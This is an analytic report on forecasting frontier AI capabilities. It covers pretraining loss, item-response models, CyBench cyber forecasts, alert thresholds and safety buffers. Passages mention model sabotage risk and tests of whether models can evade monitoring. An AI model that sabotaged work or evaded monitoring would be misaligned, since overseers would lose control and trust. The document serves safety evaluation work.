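Pretraining loss is a continuous measure that needs neither a set of tasks nor an assumed item curve. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure that developers could share. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of a text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is exp(loss). A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as about a fair coin toss.

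The loss also determines how far the model could compress the text, so equal steps in loss are equal gains in compression, though not necessarily in capability. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which has exact units but only a loose, non-linear relation to intelligence. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on some tests stayed flat as the loss fell, until it crossed a threshold.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase and found about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a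 loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what they will be, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing losses for the company's own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table sets some of these losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

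| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within each company. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Kaplan's explanation is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Faisal, in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), reports his conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. This means a low loss is evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may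 be capable too.

Lewis's objection applies to the 22 points, which may not be a definite amount of capability. Kaplan's argument still holds because it can rest on the models' order alone. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score on the index, and changing the spacing of either scale would not change which model ranks higher on it. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

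METR's observation that the ECI didn't accelerate as much as OpenAI's loss is weaker evidence of a conflict, because two measures can always agree on order and still accelerate at different points. Another possible explanation, from METR, is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis.

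The loss could miss large gains in dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. During that period, in late 2025, OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise, so tracking the loss would probably not have warned of this gain.

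Comparing losses between developers is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 120, its loss per token is 0.92 when the passage has 130 tokens and 0.67 when it has 180. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in how text is divided into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits its test text is small.

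Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss could lead developers to alter the end of pretraining so that the measured loss looks worse but the finished model is no weaker. Customers would not notice the change. Developers might also put smaller models through heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. He would keep loss as an early signal and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

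## Forecasting onset and setting an alert level

A forecast of onset joins two curves. One describes how ability grows with training compute or time, and the other is the item curve, which turns ability into a pass rate. If ability starts at θ₀ and grows by g logits a year, the expected pass rate on a task after t years is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ₀ + gt − b))).

Testers can estimate θ₀ from easier tasks. If they also know the difficulty b and discrimination a of a task that no AI model has yet passed, they can forecast the pass rate on it. The straight line is an assumption that only past data can justify.

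### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried an early version of this on nearly 100 public models. Their main analysis covered 77 models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum, which roughly measures general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second for reasoning and a third for programming brought the total to about 97%.

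Within each family, these capabilities rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although some families gained more from the same compute than others. For each new task, Ruan and colleagues then fitted

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α,

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three capabilities. This resembles an item response formula with three traits, except that each S comes directly from the benchmark scores.

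They tested the method on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and Persian-QA. They used only models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² operations to predict the results of larger ones, and the predictions were far better than those from a curve based on compute alone. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to cut that limit to a quarter because too many of the smaller models could already do them. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The predictions held up, which is better evidence than a good fit to old data.

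The same method predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from the scores of weaker models, but there were very few strong models to check it on. The method also needs some weaker models to do at least slightly better than chance on the task, because the data can't determine β and α if every model scores zero.

### Ability against compute

Truong and colleagues replaced the weighted sums with an item response model. They assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute,

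θ = k log C + m,

and averaged the item curves of a benchmark's questions to get its expected score. Their data came from 6,612 saved copies of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text, and from 37,682 multiple-choice questions on ten benchmarks. They estimated the questions' properties from five of the mixtures. For the other 20, they gave each model only 50 questions per benchmark and used the smaller models to forecast which mixture would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model.

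They counted how often the forecast ranked two mixtures correctly. Their method beat the alternatives on four benchmarks, tied with the best traditional method on three, and failed on the three where it had found no trend. It used 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks, or 500 out of 37,682, which is a saving of 98.7% rather than the 99.9% they reported. Estimating the questions' properties also required full results for a fifth of the mixtures, so the saving over the whole study was nearer 79%. Later studies could reuse those estimates and save more.

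Ranking mixtures correctly is easier than predicting a date accurately. Applying a forecast from one test to another also requires both to measure the same ability. Abilities on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two science tests, correlated at 0.99, but those on the 2024 and 2025 tests from a maths competition correlated at only 0.80. Truong and colleagues' method also needs question difficulties from earlier results, which don't exist for a dangerous task that no model has passed. They acknowledge that this requirement limits the method to established benchmarks.

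### A forecast for capture-the-flag challenges

Nobody appears to have published an item response forecast for a dangerous task and checked it later. The closest test, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025), concerns the 40 CyBench challenges. The paper extrapolates the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, then converts the ratings into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve. On six older benchmarks, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, though some test periods lasted only two months.

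They forecast that the best agents would score 66% on CyBench in January 2026, or 55% with a simple scaffold. They expected a score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

Progress was faster than forecast. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 passed 82% of its single attempts on the challenges the company ran. The forecast's log-odds rise linearly with time, which puts a score of 82% around July 2026, eight months later. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on a subset of 35 challenges. Even if it had failed the other five, its score would have been 87.5%, a level the forecast reached only around October 2026.

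Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too slow, because they fitted it mostly to models that improved through pretraining and did not account for models that reason at length before answering. Their interval therefore covered uncertainty about the trend's slope but not a change of trend. Ho and colleagues face the same difficulty. They forecast a rise of 1.8 units over three years on their own scale, but the rise would be about 1.1 units at the rate they measured before April 2024 and about 2.1 at the later rate.

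### A worked alert level

An alert level is the ability level at which a developer begins to prepare, before models can do the dangerous task reliably. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 4 and follows the Rasch formula, and the developer sets the alert at a pass rate of 10%. The log-odds of 10% are −2.2, so the alert level is 4 − 2.2 = 1.8. The current model has an ability of 1.2 and passes about 6% of the time. If ability grows by 1.5 logits a year, models will reach the alert level in about five months and a 50% pass rate in just under two years.

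If the ability estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the 95% range for ability runs from 0.6 to 1.8, and the current pass rate could be anything from 3% to 10%. The alert could be due immediately or in about ten months. The table shows these two cases and the effect of changing the other inputs one at a time.

| Change to the example | Months to a 10% pass rate | Months to a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
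| None | 5 | 22 |
| Current ability is 0.6 | 10 | 27 |
| Current ability is 1.8 | 0 | 18 |
| Ability grows by 3 logits a year | 2 | 11 |
| Difficulty is 3 | Already passed | 14 |
| Difficulty is 5 | 13 | 30 |
| Discrimination is 2 | 14 | 22 |

The time between the alert and even odds is

ln 9 / (a × g),

which is about 18 months in the original example. It doesn't depend on the current ability or the task's difficulty, so errors in those two numbers move both dates together. Doubling the discrimination halves the warning to nine months, and so does doubling the rate of growth. The shape of the growth curve is uncertain too: in Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, two curves that fitted about equally well gave dates ten months apart.

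Errors in the ability and difficulty estimates also add up. If ability has a standard error of 0.3 and difficulty has none, there is a 2% chance that the current model is already past the alert level. If difficulty also has a standard error of 0.5, that chance rises to 15%. Running more tests on the model would reduce only the error in ability.

### Difficulty without any passes

Evaluators usually estimate the difficulty of such a task from human completion time or expert judgment. CyBench uses the time the first human team took to solve each challenge in a competition. Anthropic rates its own challenges from 0 to 10 with a system called SOLVE, based on factors such as the complexity of the code and the difficulty of developing an exploit. The ratings come with approximate completion times, from under an hour and a half for easy challenges to far more than four hours for hard ones. These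 times are for one person working alone, so an hour on Anthropic's scale doesn't indicate the same difficulty as an hour on CyBench's.

Errors in human time can shift the forecast by months. In BRIDGE, each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. If that ratio held in the worked example, a recorded time that was off by a factor of two would shift the dates by about seven months. The 4.7-fold spread that Moss found among tasks of equal length would shift them by 15 months.

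Testers can check their ratings on tasks that models have only recently begun to pass. For example, AISI reports success rates separately for four levels of capture-the-flag challenge: non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Testers could set aside the practitioner results, forecast them from the ratings and the results on the two easier levels, and measure how far off the predicted dates were. A forecast for expert tasks should have an error margin at least that wide.

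### Thresholds and safety buffers in developers' frameworks

Most frontier safety frameworks describe their thresholds in words. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the cyberattack thresholds and found many vague terms, such as "meaningful" or "material" uplift. A few companies were more specific. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws. Meta's refers to flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. It is the closest to an item difficulty because it states how long the task would take humans.

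*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. On quantitative capability thresholds, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less, and none stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. The grades apply to published commitments, not to what companies do internally, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the paper graded.

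Verdicts on particular models can be just as hard to place on a scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a cyber test with 10 long attack scenarios and 40 single-skill challenges. It calls the model's offensive capability "competent but clearly bounded". Readers can't tell from this wording how soon a successor might cross a threshold.

Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* similarly recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. An ability scale lets developers calculate the size of this safety buffer:

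buffer = g × (time between tests + time to prepare safeguards) + allowance for error.

If a developer tests every six months and needs another six to prepare, ability can rise by 1.5 logits over that year. Adding 0.5 for measurement error makes a buffer of 2 logits. A developer that must be ready by the time models have a 50% chance of passing the task should then set the alert at an ability of 2, where the pass rate is 12%. Allowing for a model about five months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was, would add another 0.6 logits to the buffer.

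This calculation requires a testing schedule, and seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for committing to one. Naver promised a test every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Anthropic was the only company to specify both a time interval and an increase in compute.

A larger buffer also causes more false alarms. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* warns that an overly strict test can restrict useful models and make people distrust its results when a real risk appears.

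Jackson and colleagues object to any strict cutoff, because it treats a model just above the line as risky and one just below it as safe. In the worked example, models with estimated abilities of 1.7 and 1.9 would fall on opposite sides of the alert even though the test can't reliably tell them apart. A developer could instead act when the probability of having passed the alert exceeds a set figure, such as 10%. A sharp line is meant to prevent arguments after the results are in, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* asks for thresholds that experts can readily agree a model has or hasn't crossed. A probability can meet that requirement if the developer fixes the tasks, the formula and the figure beforehand.

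Developers can also remove numerical thresholds from their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber ones in July 2025, and that xAI left them out of the final version a month later. An early draft of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

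Anthropic had no cyber threshold in November 2025. It said it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause catastrophic damage, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises this because Opus 4.6 had by then reached the top of the available cyber tests. Without harder tests or a threshold, decisions depended on the company's discretion.

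Anthropic built in a buffer for the risk that a model might sabotage people's work. It committed early to writing risk reports to the standard of its next AI research threshold for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, saying it did not want to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that model but thought the company's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

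When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argued that it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This argument relies on ranking the models by overall capability, which can hide differences in a single dangerous skill. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 was almost as good as the stronger Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but far behind it at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic attributed this to its decision not to train Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

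### Single successes, attackers and safeguards

A 50% pass rate is a reasonable danger level for an attack that has to work the first time. If an attacker can retry unnoticed, a pass rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. On the task of difficulty 4, a 1% pass rate corresponds to an ability of −0.6. At 1.5 logits a year, models would have reached that level 14 months before the current model, and an alert at 1.8 would come far too late. Developers therefore need to report the ability estimate, the pass rate on the dangerous task and the number of attempts.

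Anthropic thinks attackers can retry against web applications with little effort, so even a moderate success rate could be useful to them. It thinks success on its network challenges after many attempts would help experts more than novices, who need the model to do everything. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5% on CyBench with ten attempts per challenge and about 60% with one.

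Attackers also differ in patience. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes patient attackers who can wait for favourable conditions, study the target and learn from failed attempts. If they learn, their later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, so a formula that assumes a constant pass rate will underestimate the danger.

An ability estimate doesn't include the effect of safeguards either. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with the model from the worked example, which succeeds 6% of the time. The developer's filters block 99% of the attempts, and defenders stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.06. If someone finds a way around the filters so that they block only half the attempts, the expected number rises fiftyfold to 3. Raising the model's ability from 1.2 to 4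 with the filters intact would increase it only about eightfold, to 0.5.

Jackson and colleagues propose combining such factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. For instance, a change in model capability would alter the estimated quality of malicious code, and then the estimated chance of a successful attack. For parts of the network with little data, the researchers would use experts' estimates, weighted by each expert's confidence. An ability estimate and its standard error could supply one part of the network.
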